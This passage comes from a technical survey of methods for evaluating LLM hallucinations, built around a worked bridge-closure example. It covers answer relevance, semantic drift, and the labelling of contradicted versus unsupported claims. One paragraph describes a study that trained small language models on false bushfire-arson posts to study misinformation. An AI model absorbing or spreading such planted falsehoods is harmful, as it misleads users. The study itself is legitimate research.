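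Hao and colleagues conclude that the perfect rate consistently declines as constraints are added. For lists, the rate was lower on hard queries than on easy ones in 16 of 21 comparisons, but higher in the other five. On questions about culture, for instance, Llama 3 70B's rate rose from 48% on easy queries to 66% on hard ones.

Models missed the subject or action of a request more often than details of time or place. They also favoured famous examples, sometimes while stating the fact that ruled them out. For example, when asked for festivals celebrated only in England, GPT-4o gave Midsummer "despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia and Baltic States". When one of three articles was missing, GPT-4o usually invented one, which accounted for 81% to 95% of its failures, depending on the topic.

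### Comparison with human scores

To test the Constraint Score, Hao and colleagues collected human scores for 1,000 answers from the omission tasks. They compared these with the Constraint Score and with a simpler method, in which GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10 how fully an answer addresses the query. The mean squared error against the human scores was 0.50 for the Constraint Score and 4.72 for the direct rating, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points.

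The comparison favours the Constraint Score, because the human raters had to use its method. They split each query into constraints with the same priority levels, marked each constraint and calculated a Constraint Score. The prompt for the direct rating also describes the three priority levels, but it lets GPT-4o decide how to turn its findings into a number. Some of the difference between the methods must therefore come from the formula. The result shows that GPT-4o can apply this rubric much as people do, but not whether readers without the rubric would rank the answers in the same order.

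Hao and colleagues describe the direct rating as biased because it averaged 0.73 points below the human scores. But a constant error of that size would contribute only 0.53 to the mean squared error of 4.72. The rest comes from rating some answers far too high and others far too low. The Constraint Score averaged 0.47 points above the human scores, which accounts for almost half of its much smaller mean squared error.

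### How many of the failed answers were true?

A separate measure of unresponsive answers is useful mainly when those answers are factually accurate, because ordinary fact-checking would miss them. Hao and colleagues measure this for the list questions with "Fact", the percentage of hallucinated responses that are factually accurate. For easy questions about culture, it was 54.9% for GPT-4o and 81.7% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

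By that definition, fact-checking would catch about 45% of GPT-4o's failures and 18% of the smaller model's. But Hao and colleagues contradict the definition when they conclude that larger models' failures are harder to detect by checking facts because larger models have lower figures. That conclusion would follow only if the figure were the share of failures that fact-checking catches, as its full name, "Factual Verifiable Hallucination Rate", suggests.

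Under either reading, at least 30% of the failures in every group were accurate. GPT-4o's figure ranged from 30.0% to 63.5% across topics and difficulty levels, so the minimum is 30% if the figure means "accurate" and 36% if it means "caught by a fact-check". The fact-check prompt also covered whether the answer neglected information that the query required, so some true but incomplete answers may have counted as factual errors.

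### Working back from the answer to the question

Another approach is to guess the question from the answer. It comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a set of measures for systems that retrieve passages and then write an answer from them. An LLM reads only the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the real one, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The answer relevance score is the average cosine similarity between the generated questions and the real one:

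Answer relevance = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

Here q is the real question, q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones, and a similarity of 1 means the two questions' embedding vectors point in the same direction. The current Ragas documentation, *Answer Relevancy*, lists three generated questions as the default. In its example, the user asks where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, so it scores lower than an answer that also names Paris.

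The score is designed not to measure truth. Answer C would probably lead to "Why was it closed, and for how long?", which is almost the real question. Changing "three months" to "seven months" in the answer would not change that question. Answer E also leads to a question about the cost of the repair, so it could well score below answer C despite having the correct dates.

The score has no natural pass mark either. In the documentation, a complete and correct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl gets 0.92. Long answers are likely to be harder to score, because three questions can't represent dozens of claims and useful background in an answer can lead to questions that the user never asked.

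Vague answers are also a problem. Answer D, "Bridges are sometimes closed to keep people safe", suggests the question "Why are bridges sometimes closed?", which is fairly close to the real one. Later versions of the prompt therefore also ask the LLM whether the answer is non-committal. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a page from a genetics project's code repository, reproduces wording that defines this as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" as an example. In NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which describes a reimplementation of the Ragas logic, the score drops to 0 if the LLM flags the answer as non-committal every time it generates a question. Answer D would then score 0, but so would an honest "I don't know", even when the source doesn't contain the answer.

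Es and colleagues tested the original version, which had no such flag, on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one normal answer and one that was deliberately incomplete, and two people chose the more relevant one. The answer they chose got the higher score in 78% of pairs. When ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the human choice in 52% of pairs. When it picked the better answer directly, it matched in 40%, while guessing would match in 50%. With one pair per page, 78% is only 39 of 50 pairs. The test also covered only incomplete answers, not answers like A, which is complete but about something else.

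*ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, still includes the method among its four main measures. Newer evidence on Ragas is less encouraging, though it may not concern this score alone. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) ran several sets of measures on the same Qwen model and compared the results with human judgments. The correlation for Ragas, on what appears to be the completeness of answers, was 0.44 for closed questions and 0.28 for open-ended ones, which are closer to the questions that long-form answers address.

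### Looking for the requested detail

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowHalu*, deal with true but useless answers before they check any facts. They call these non-fabrication hallucinations and list five kinds:

- **Vague or broad:** the main language of Barcelona is "European languages".
- **Parroting:** asked for the title of John Steinbeck's novel about the Dust Bowl, the model replies that Steinbeck wrote about the Dust Bowl.
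- **Misinterpretation:** asked for the capital of France, it replies that France is in Europe.
- **Negation:** the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is "not Charles Dickens".
- **Overgeneralization:** asked what types of films Christopher Nolan has worked on, it replies "biographical film".

Asking a language model to spot such answers directly produced too many false alarms. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead ask it to extract the specific detail that the question requested. If it can't find one, it returns "NONE", and the answer counts as a hallucination without further checks. All other answers go on to fact-checking. (The FACTS Grounding benchmark also has a separate eligibility test for whether an answer addresses the request.)

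For the bridge answers, the two methods would probably produce something like this:

| Answer | Question generated by Ragas | Detail extracted by KnowHalu |
|---|---|---|
| A | When did it open, and how many lanes does it carry? | NONE |
| B | What did inspectors find, and what is steel? | Corrosion |
| C | Why was it closed, and for how long? | Corrosion, three months |
| D | Why are bridges sometimes closed? | NONE, or "safety" |
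| E | When and why was it closed, and what did the repair cost? | Corrosion, March to October 2019 |

Answer A fails the extraction step. Answer C passes it, and the fact-check can then catch the wrong duration if it finds the right evidence. But answer B also passes the extraction step, because it contains one of the two details requested. The step suits short answers to questions that ask for one thing. A long-form version would have to repeat it for each part of the query, much as the Constraint Score does.

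Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the extraction step on 1,000 questions from HaluEval, a collection that pairs correct answers with wrong ones written by ChatGPT. They used Starling-7B, a small open model, with evidence from Wikipedia. With plain-text evidence, adding the step raised the share of wrong answers caught from 53.4% to 68.2% and lowered the share of correct answers accepted from 71.7% to 69.9%. Results were similar when they condensed the evidence into short subject–relation–object statements.

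Half the answers in that test were bad, and the instructions for writing the bad ones called for non-answers as well as falsehoods. If the same rates held elsewhere, the step would improve overall accuracy only where more than about one answer in ten is bad. Below that share, the good answers wrongly rejected would outnumber the extra bad ones caught.

### Agreement on responsiveness

All these measures assume that people can tell whether an answer responds to a query. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that this can be hard. They trained small language models on false social media posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Two people labelled the 240 resulting texts without knowing how each model had been trained.

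The two raters agreed all 240 times on whether a text asserted that people had been arrested for arson (a kappa of 1). They agreed only 126 times, or 52.5%, on whether the text was responsive. They would have agreed about 46% of the time by chance, given how often each of them used each label, so kappa was only 0.122. Tian and Rizoiu decided not to report any results that depended on the responsiveness label.

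The difference in definitions probably contributed. The arrest label has a precise rule. It applies only when a text affirms the claim, so mere mentions, denials and quotations the text doesn't endorse don't count. The paper gives no comparable rule for responsiveness. One prompt asked for a short news brief about a police update of 6 January 2020, and one model wrote only that the number of fires in New South Wales had risen to 1,366 on that date. The text is short, on topic and correctly dated, but it doesn't mention the police or their update, so raters could reasonably disagree about whether it responds to the prompt.

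The texts themselves may also have made the task harder. Some were repetitive or incoherent, and raters might agree more often about the output of a stronger model. Es and colleagues' two annotators agreed on the more relevant answer in about 90% of pairs, but they were comparing two answers, one of them deliberately incomplete. That is easier than deciding whether a single answer is responsive enough. (Schemes that ask experts to mark long answers as incomplete face the same difficulty.)

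Breaking the query into conditions may help raters agree. The question "Does this text report what the police announced?" is less like "Is this text responsive?" and more like the arrest question, on which the raters never disagreed. Raters would still have to agree on the conditions, and an open request such as "brief me on the fires" states very few.

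## Answers that drift off topic

Even if an answer meets every condition in the query, it can still wander into something else. Researchers call this drift, but they use the word for three different changes:

- **Leaving the question:** the text moves on to things the user didn't ask about.
- **Leaving the evidence:** the text moves on to things the source doesn't cover.
- **Losing accuracy:** later statements are wrong more often than earlier ones.

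Answer B shows the first two. It starts with the corroded cables, moves on to the chemistry of corrosion and ends with a definition of steel. Every sentence is true, but the user didn't ask about chemistry or steel, and the source mentions neither. The two can also occur separately. If answer E went on to give the year the bridge opened, the source would support that detail, but it wouldn't help answer the question. The repair cost is closely related to the question but isn't supported by the source.

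In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) define semantic drift as text diverging from the subject set by the prompt and becoming less relevant, coherent or truthful as it goes on. Their score is narrower than this definition because it measures a fall in accuracy, not a change of subject.

### The semantic drift score

The score depends on the order of correct and incorrect facts:

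1. Split the text into single facts and keep them in order.
2. Label each fact 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 if not.
3. For every possible split, average the share of supported facts before it and the share of unsupported facts after it.
4. Take the highest average as the score. The split that produces it is the drift point.

For N facts with labels s₁ to s_N, and k facts before the split:

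Drift score = max over k of ½ × [(s₁ + … + s_k) ÷ k + ((1 − s_{k+1}) + … + (1 − s_N)) ÷ (N − k)]

A further setting, m, is the smallest number of facts allowed on either side of the split.

Suppose a longer answer about the Orrin Bridge makes eight claims:

| Order | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge closed in 2019 | 1 |
| 2 | Its cables had corroded | 1 |
| 3 | Inspectors found the corrosion in January | 0 |
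| 4 | The closure began in March | 1 |
| 5 | It ended in October | 1 |
| 6 | The repair cost 4 million | 0 |
| 7 | Workers replaced twelve cables | 0 |
| 8 | They painted the towers green | 0 |

A split after claim 2 gives ½ × (2/2 + 4/6), or 0.83. A split after claim 4 gives 0.75. A split after claim 5 gives the highest score, ½ × (4/5 + 3/3), or 0.90, because four of the first five claims are supported and the last three are all unsupported. The answer scores this high even though all eight claims are about the bridge.

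The score also depends on the evidence used to check the answer. Answer B has the labels 1, 0, 0 and the maximum score of 1.00 when it is checked against the source. It has the labels 1, 1, 1 and a score of 0.50 when it is checked against the world.

Relevance affects the score only through the checker's decision to label each claim true or false. In one of Spataru and colleagues' examples, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea adds that Mariah Carey is a singer. The checker marks this true claim as false because it is irrelevant. But in another example it marks "Melbourne is a city in Australia" as true. A digression may therefore count as an error or not, and the final score doesn't show which of the claims marked false are actually false.

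### The biography experiments

Spataru and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. They checked the facts against Wikipedia with a version of FActScore. The biographies averaged about 44 facts, of which 44.6% were supported, and the average drift score was 0.78. Six other models of the time, including GPT-4, had average drift scores between 0.77 and 0.79, although their shares of supported facts ranged from 25% to 54%.

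The researchers consider these scores very high because they expect about 0.5 from text with no clear separation between right and wrong facts. But choosing the best split raises the score. Eight facts that alternate between right and wrong, starting with a right one, score 0.79 when split after the first fact. If the first fact is right and m is 1, the score is at least ½ × (1 + the share of the remaining facts that are wrong). For text with 44.6% of its facts supported, this minimum is about 0.78, the same as the reported average, so the average alone is weak evidence of drift.

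Requiring three facts on each side lowers the score of the alternating sequence to 0.63, while 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. A shuffling test gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the biographies that scored 0.75 or more, about 40% of the total, and shuffled the labels in each one 1,000 times. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original order, so the correct facts in these biographies really were concentrated near the start.

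The decline often began early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten correct facts before the first wrong one. A biography could stay on its subject throughout and still contain errors. One about Queen Suthida of Thailand gave some correct details, then described her as a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.

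### Stopping early

If accuracy falls as the text goes on, cutting the text short should raise factual precision. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of deciding when to stop:

- **End marker:** stop as soon as the marker that ends a text is among the model's five most likely next tokens.
- **Mismatch:** have the model write three more biographies of the same person, and measure how far each sentence differs from its closest match in them. Stop before the first sentence whose mismatch is more than 50% higher than that of the opening sentence.
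- **Drift point:** stop at the best split. This is only a reference point, because finding it requires the correct labels.

They also tried writing five versions of each sentence and keeping the one with the least mismatch, without stopping early. The numbers of correct and wrong facts below follow from the first two columns:

| Method | Facts per biography | Supported | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
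|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| End marker | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Mismatch | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Best of five sentences | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |

The mismatch rule removed 82% of the wrong facts but also more than half of the correct ones. That may suit medical advice, where a false statement can do more harm than a missing one, but it doesn't suit a user who needs a complete report. Choosing among five sentences kept about as many correct facts as the full text and removed nearly a quarter of the wrong ones, but it took tens of times as much computation.

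Another experiment let the model query a separate question-answering system while it wrote biographies. Asking one question per biography made almost no difference to accuracy. The model also sometimes drifted off topic in the everyday sense, finishing a biography and then starting a new paragraph about its calls to the question-answering system.

### Error rate by position

The mismatch rule also gives a rough comparison of earlier and later text. About 68% of the facts before the stopping point were correct, compared with 34% of those after it. But the rule picks a point where the model has become inconsistent, so the gap isn't due to position alone.

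Newer evidence points to a smaller decline. Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-4o's short and long biographies give a rough estimate that accuracy drops from 94.5% in the first 100 words of a 500-word biography to 89.5% in the remaining 400. This assumes that the first 100 words are as accurate as a 100-word biography and that claims are spread evenly. The two studies used different prompts and checking methods, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model, but the later part of GPT-4o's text was still mostly right.

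Errors may also build up over a conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, collected 1,103 dialogues of six to ten rounds between pairs of ChatGPT or GPT-4 models. Among the dialogues with errors, more had an error both in a given round and in an earlier one than only in that round or only earlier. The group with both grew as the dialogues went on, and the researchers conclude that hallucinations snowball.

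Some of that growth would occur even if every round carried the same risk, because the number of dialogues with at least one error rises as rounds accumulate. A difficult topic could also cause errors throughout a dialogue without one error leading to the next. A better test would compare the error rate in rounds that follow an error with the rate in equally late rounds that don't.

### Measuring relevance sentence by sentence

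An evaluator can detect a change of subject by comparing each sentence with the query. One method uses embedding vectors, as Ragas does, but without generating questions. It flags any sentence whose cosine similarity to the query falls below a chosen threshold. In answer B, the sentence about steel would probably score lowest.

If the evaluator instead compared each sentence with the one before it, answer B might pass, because it moves in small steps from corroded cables to iron and then to steel. Some sentences also need rewriting before they can be compared. "It ended in October" has little in common with a question about a bridge until someone replaces "it" with "the closure of the Orrin Bridge".

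Useful background can look like a digression. "A suspension bridge hangs from its cables, so weak cables can bring down the deck" would help explain why corrosion led to a closure, but it doesn't mention the closure, 2019 or a duration. "The bridge closed in 2019 for a certain length of time" closely resembles the query but gives the user almost no information. Answer C would also score well, because it is about the right subject even though its duration is wrong.

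An LLM judge can be more flexible. It reads the query and decides whether each sentence helps to answer it. SAFE, a method for checking individual claims, uses an LLM to filter out irrelevant ones. With suitable instructions, a judge could accept the sentence about suspension bridges as an explanation. Someone still has to decide how much background is acceptable, which may differ between a one-line reply and a research report. Answer C would also pass this check.

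### What "irrelevant" means in FELM and DiaHalu

Human labelling schemes also disagree about relevance. In *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) divided 847 ChatGPT answers into 4,425 segments, many of them single sentences. Experts marked the segments that contained factual errors and assigned each error one of four types: a knowledge error, a reasoning error, irrelevant content, or being fooled by a false premise or joke in the prompt. They could therefore label a true but off-topic sentence, such as the one about steel in answer B, as irrelevant only if they also marked it as a factual error.

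They define irrelevant content as content unrelated to the prompt, but their example doesn't fit that definition. When asked for a country where most people love playing rugby, ChatGPT replies that rugby is a national passion in New Zealand. The reply is clearly related to the prompt. At worst, it might be unresponsive because it doesn't show that most New Zealanders love playing the game.

DiaHalu's annotation guidelines use one label, "irrelevance", for both replies that have nothing to do with the topic and replies that misunderstand the grammar of a question. In one example, two speakers are discussing a father who works at a police station when one of them remarks that teachers need skills too. A reply that was still about the police station but misread the question would get the same label. For the Orrin Bridge, the label could cover both answer A, which is about the right bridge throughout,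 and an answer about a different bridge. A developer would need to know whether the model had misread the question, as in answer A, or lost track of the subject.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, survey benchmarks for detecting hallucinations and warn that similar categories in different schemes don't match one to one. For example, FactCheckBench, one of the benchmarks they cover, uses "irrelevant" for retrieved evidence unrelated to a claim.

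### How common the labels were, and how far raters agreed

Irrelevant content was fairly rare in FELM, making up at most about 6% of all segments. Experts found errors in 785 segments, but 270 of these were in mathematics and reasoning, where all errors counted as reasoning errors. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe knowledge errors as the most common type, so irrelevant content can account for at most half of the remaining 515.

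In DiaHalu, irrelevance appears to account for about 12% of the errors in conversations about knowledge, 18% in those about practical tasks and 30% in casual chat, or roughly 65 cases in all. The figure for casual chat needs particular caution because the instructions to both models allowed "quick topic switching". The researchers also removed some similar dialogues to balance those with and without errors, so the shares don't show how often ordinary conversations drift.

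Two experts agreed about 91% of the time on whether a FELM segment contained an error. If each had marked errors at the final rate of 18%, they would have agreed 71% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of about 0.7. DiaHalu's raters reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.88 on whether a dialogue contained a hallucination, but the process included discussing and correcting disagreements, which may have raised the score. Neither figure measures agreement on irrelevance, and Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even people needed further discussion to agree on the types of hallucination.

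LLM judges did badly at identifying irrelevance in DiaHalu. When asked for the type of the first error in a dialogue, GPT-4 had an F1 of 5.7% on irrelevance and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 11.4%, compared with 55.7% and 45.4% on reasoning errors. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) found similar trouble with a newer model, GPT-4o, on three other collections of dialogues with labelled errors. Even for error types treated as known in advance, GPT-4o chose the right one only 15% to 47% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for random guessing.

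## Contradicting the evidence and going beyond it

Answers C and E both address the whole question about the Orrin Bridge, but each makes one claim that the source doesn't support. The source contradicts answer C's "three months" and neither confirms nor contradicts answer E's repair cost of 4 million.

These findings need different responses. If the source is accurate, "three months" is false, and the source provides the correction. The repair cost might be true, but an editor who has only the source can't replace it and can only delete it or mark it as unconfirmed. In *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), annotators corrected each faulty sentence, and their example shows both replacement and deletion. One answer credited the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The correction replaces this with a title from the reference document, *On the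 division of a quadrant of a circle*. The answer also credited him with work on the decimal system, which the document doesn't mention, and the correction deletes that phrase.

A measure of support alone charges answers C and E with one error each and can't show which of them misreports the source.

### From a source and a sentence to a verdict

An entailment model reads the source and the sentence to check, and gives three probabilities that add up to 1. For the bridge they might look like this (the figures are invented):

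| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion led to the closure | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The closure lasted three months | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| The repair cost 4 million | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Developers first trained these models on pairs of short texts, often single sentences, so long sources need extra steps. SummaC, a method from 2022, splits both the source and the answer into sentences and runs the model on every pair. Its simplest version takes the highest entailment probability for each answer sentence and averages these probabilities to score the whole answer. This works badly when an answer sentence draws on two parts of the source. For example, neither sentence of the bridge passage entails "A bridge that opened in 1931 had corroded cables by 2019", although the two together do.

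AlignScore, from 2023, reduces the problem by comparing each answer sentence with longer passages. Its training also includes other tasks, such as question answering and paraphrase detection. MiniCheck, from 2024, outputs yes or no for whether a document supports a claim, and its synthetic training examples include claims that draw on several sentences.

These methods mainly measure support, so the claims about three months and 4 million would both score roughly 0.03. Averaging can hide a contradiction even more. An answer with nineteen sentences that score 0.95 and one contradicted sentence that scores 0.05 still averages 0.905.

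Checkers built on language models can return all three verdicts. The one in *ANAH-v2* (2024) uses a separate prompt for each of three steps. It first judges whether a sentence contains any factual claims. If so, it extracts the points in the reference that relate to the answer, including any that conflict with it. It then compares the answer with those points and labels it as free of hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. Without the conflicting points, a contradicted claim would look unverifiable.

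The same thing happens when a search misses the relevant passage. A checker that retrieved only the first sentence about the Orrin Bridge, on its opening and its lanes, would label "three months" undetermined. Ji, Gu and colleagues guarded against this in the original ANAH. They gave GPT-4 a few hundred words of the reference for each sentence. If a sentence remained unverifiable because the search had failed, they tried again with six times as much text, then gave the remaining cases to people. An "undetermined" label is reliable only if the search is, whereas one conflicting passage is enough to establish a contradiction.

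### Schemes that keep the distinction

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers from six models of 2023. The models answered questions from web passages, described businesses from structured records and reviews, and summarized news articles. Annotators marked the hallucinated words and gave each marked span one of four types:

- **Evident conflict:** a direct and easily checked clash with the source, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name.
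- **Subtle conflict:** wording that changes the source's meaning, for example by using a more severe term. "Inspectors condemned the bridge" would be one.
- **Evident baseless information:** invented details that nothing in the source supports.
- **Subtle baseless information:** inferences, sentiments or common assumptions that go beyond the source.

A model's output can contradict the source even when every detail in it comes from that source. One passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model advised going between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked this as an evident conflict.

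ANAH labels whole sentences as free of hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or "no fact". The last label is for sentences with nothing to check, such as "I hope my reply is helpful."

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) also consider whether a reader would mind a hallucination. They call an addition benign if it clearly goes beyond the source but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic. Other clear hallucinations are unwanted, either intrinsic (contradicted by the passage) or extrinsic (not supported, inferable or factual). A case is questionable if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination, as when a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes is described as "almost 3 hours".

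The schemes would probably label the bridge claims as follows:

| Claim | RAGTruth | ANAH | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: closed for three months | Evident conflict | Contradictory | Unwanted, intrinsic |
| E: repair cost 4 million | Evident baseless | Unverifiable | Unwanted, extrinsic |
| B: corrosion of iron is oxidation | Baseless, tagged as possibly true | Unverifiable | Benign |
| D: bridges sometimes close for safety | Subtle baseless | Unverifiable | Benign |

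FaithBench's labels are harder to apply when the source is wrong. If a passage states that water has a smell, Bao and colleagues count "water is odorless" as a hallucination. The passage contradicts it, which suggests "intrinsic", but world knowledge supports it, which suggests "benign". The definitions don't settle which label applies. The repair cost is also hard to label, because nobody can show that it isn't factual. But in one of their examples, a summary of a passage about ordering a pizza calls the pizza "yummy", and they label that extrinsic, although nobody can check it either.

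### How common each label is

Additions outnumber conflicts in both RAGTruth and ANAH. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts the hallucinated characters of each type in the RAGTruth data it analyses. In answers to questions, 7.5% were evident conflicts, 74.8% were evident baseless information and 17.7% were subtle baseless information, with no subtle conflicts. In summaries, 34.2% were conflicts, nearly all evident.

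Measuring hallucination by character count gives more weight to long additions. "Three months" has 12 characters and "the repair cost 4 million" has 25, though each is one mistake. Conflicts often involve a single wrong name or number, so they probably make up a larger share of the errors than of the erroneous characters.

ANAH counts sentences instead, across about 4,300 answers on more than 700 topics. GPT-3.5 generated some of the answers when given a reference document, and an early version of InternLM-7B, a weaker model, generated the others without one.

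| Answers | No hallucination | Contradictory | Unverifiable | No fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with reference | 89.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| English, without | 41.3% | 24.1% | 32.9% | 1.7% |
| Chinese, with reference | 74.9% | 8.0% | 16.1% | 1.1% |
| Chinese, without | 31.8% | 28.1% | 35.9% | 4.3% |

The paper's text reverses this comparison, stating that hallucinations were more common with a reference. Because the two groups came from different models, the table can't show how much the reference helped. But contradictions made up between 33% and 44% of the hallucinated sentences in every row, whereas they were rare in BEGIN because the order of its labelling rule meant that almost nothing could be labelled a contradiction.

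FaithBench covers only difficult summaries, on which automatic detectors disagreed, so its rates don't apply to ordinary output. Each summary gets the worst label given to any part of it. Across ten models from 2024 or earlier, an average of 56% of summaries were unwanted, 10% questionable, 10% benign and 23% fully consistent.

Whether benign additions count as errors affects the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, at 49%. Also counting questionable and benign hallucinations raises its rate to 84% and drops it to a tie for seventh. GPT-4o ranks first when only unwanted hallucinations count, but it ranks below GPT-3.5 Turbo when all three categories count.

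### Agreement and missed errors

Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 78.8% on individual spans. If each had marked hallucinations in 43% of answers, the share in the final data, they would have agreed 51% of the time by chance. That implies a kappa of about 0.83 for whole answers. Neither agreement rate measures how often they chose the same type of hallucination.

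In ANAH, GPT-4's draft labels matched the final human labels for 90.2% of sentences without a hallucination, 83.7% of contradictory ones, 75.7% of unverifiable ones and 28.7% of those with no fact. Annotators made the final labels by revising GPT-4's drafts, which may have raised all four figures. The order is still informative, since an annotator can point to the passage that a claim contradicts, but to call a claim unverifiable they must be confident that no passage supports or contradicts it.

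In FaithBench, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It was 0.679 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. The low agreement on "questionable" is partly due to how the label is defined. These figures were calculated after a round of discussion, before which alpha was as low as 0 in some cases.

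Annotators can also agree and both miss an error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined set. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked nothing. In one, the source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

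The refined labels add 3,540 spans in the changed cases. About 39% are unsupported generalizations, 25% are errors of number or logic, 18% are inferences stated as fact, and 8% come from the model's prior knowledge. Most of the added spans go beyond the source without openly conflicting with it, so the original data probably undercounts baseless information in particular.

### What a merged label hides

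Many evaluations still group claims that the evidence contradicts with claims it can't settle. Four of the datasets in *TRUE*, including BEGIN, had separate labels for the two, but *TRUE* counted both as inconsistent. Part of the reasoning was that detailed error labels had become useful in machine translation only after years of progress, and that systems writing from a source were still at an early stage. That argument was made in 2022 and is much weaker now.

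Bang and colleagues use a checker that labels contradictory and unverifiable sentences separately, but their main score is the share of sentences with either label. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if it contains a marked span of any type. The researchers acknowledge that this rule ignores the type and severity of the error.

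A merged score can hide that a detector misses most errors of one kind. The method in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* compares numerical representations of the answer's text with those of the source. It found 75.8% of the evident baseless text and 82.9% of the subtle baseless text, but only 15.8% of the evident conflicts and 18.3% of the subtle ones. Its overall recall, weighted by the number of characters, is still about 66%, and it rises to 83% for answers to questions, where conflicts are rare.

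The researchers suspect that baseless text stands out because it often contains information that appears nowhere in the source. By the same reasoning, answer C would be harder to catch than answer E, because "three months" is closer to the source's dates than a repair cost is to anything in the passage.

Merging the two labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Ji, Gu and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model to apply ANAH's four labels. Of 181 contradictory sentences in the test set, it labelled 100 correctly, called 32 unverifiable and found no hallucination in 49. The same output is 55% accurate on these sentences with separate labels and 73% accurate with merged ones, because the 32 labelled unverifiable then count as correct.

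Even the merged question can be difficult. On FaithBench's hard cases, three versions of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 50.5% to 55.0%, where guessing gives 50%. TRUE's entailment model scored 50.6%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.7%. FaithBench used some of these detectors to choose the cases, which lowers those detectors' scores, but it didn't use MiniCheck.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports much better results with FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge human-labelled examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, compared with 56.3% in Bao and colleagues' test without examples, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached 84.0%. Much of the earlier difficulty may therefore have come from the judges lacking information about what the annotators counted as a hallucination. Belikova and Rykov accordingly treat a score as dependent on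 both the detector and the benchmark.

### Two rules for one label

Anyone who wants a single yes-or-no label has to decide whether undetermined claims count as errors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two common rules as formulas. R is the reference, a is the answer and c is a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. An answer gets 1 if it counts as hallucinated and 0 if not:

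y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some c in a has R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or has verifiable(c) and not true(c)

A claim is "verifiable" if it is specific, such as a date, name or number, and "true" if the human raters judge it correct. The first rule counts anything the reference doesn't support. The second counts only contradictions and specific falsehoods. With the source passage as the reference, the bridge answers come out like this:

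| Answer | Any unsupported claim | Contradicted or false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | Unclear |

Under the second rule, the formula and the raters' instructions give Answer E different scores. No record can confirm the repair cost, so raters can't judge it true, and the formula gives 1. But under the instructions, raters give a 1 only if they find a claim false, so Answer E would get 0.

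The choice matters because researchers often test hallucination detectors on questions with short reference answers and label the test answers automatically. Several well-known studies counted an answer as correct if its overlap with the reference passed a fixed threshold. Valjakka and colleagues argue that such labels measure whether the reference supports the answer, even when the researchers want to know whether the answer is true.

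### Changing the rule in a judge's prompt

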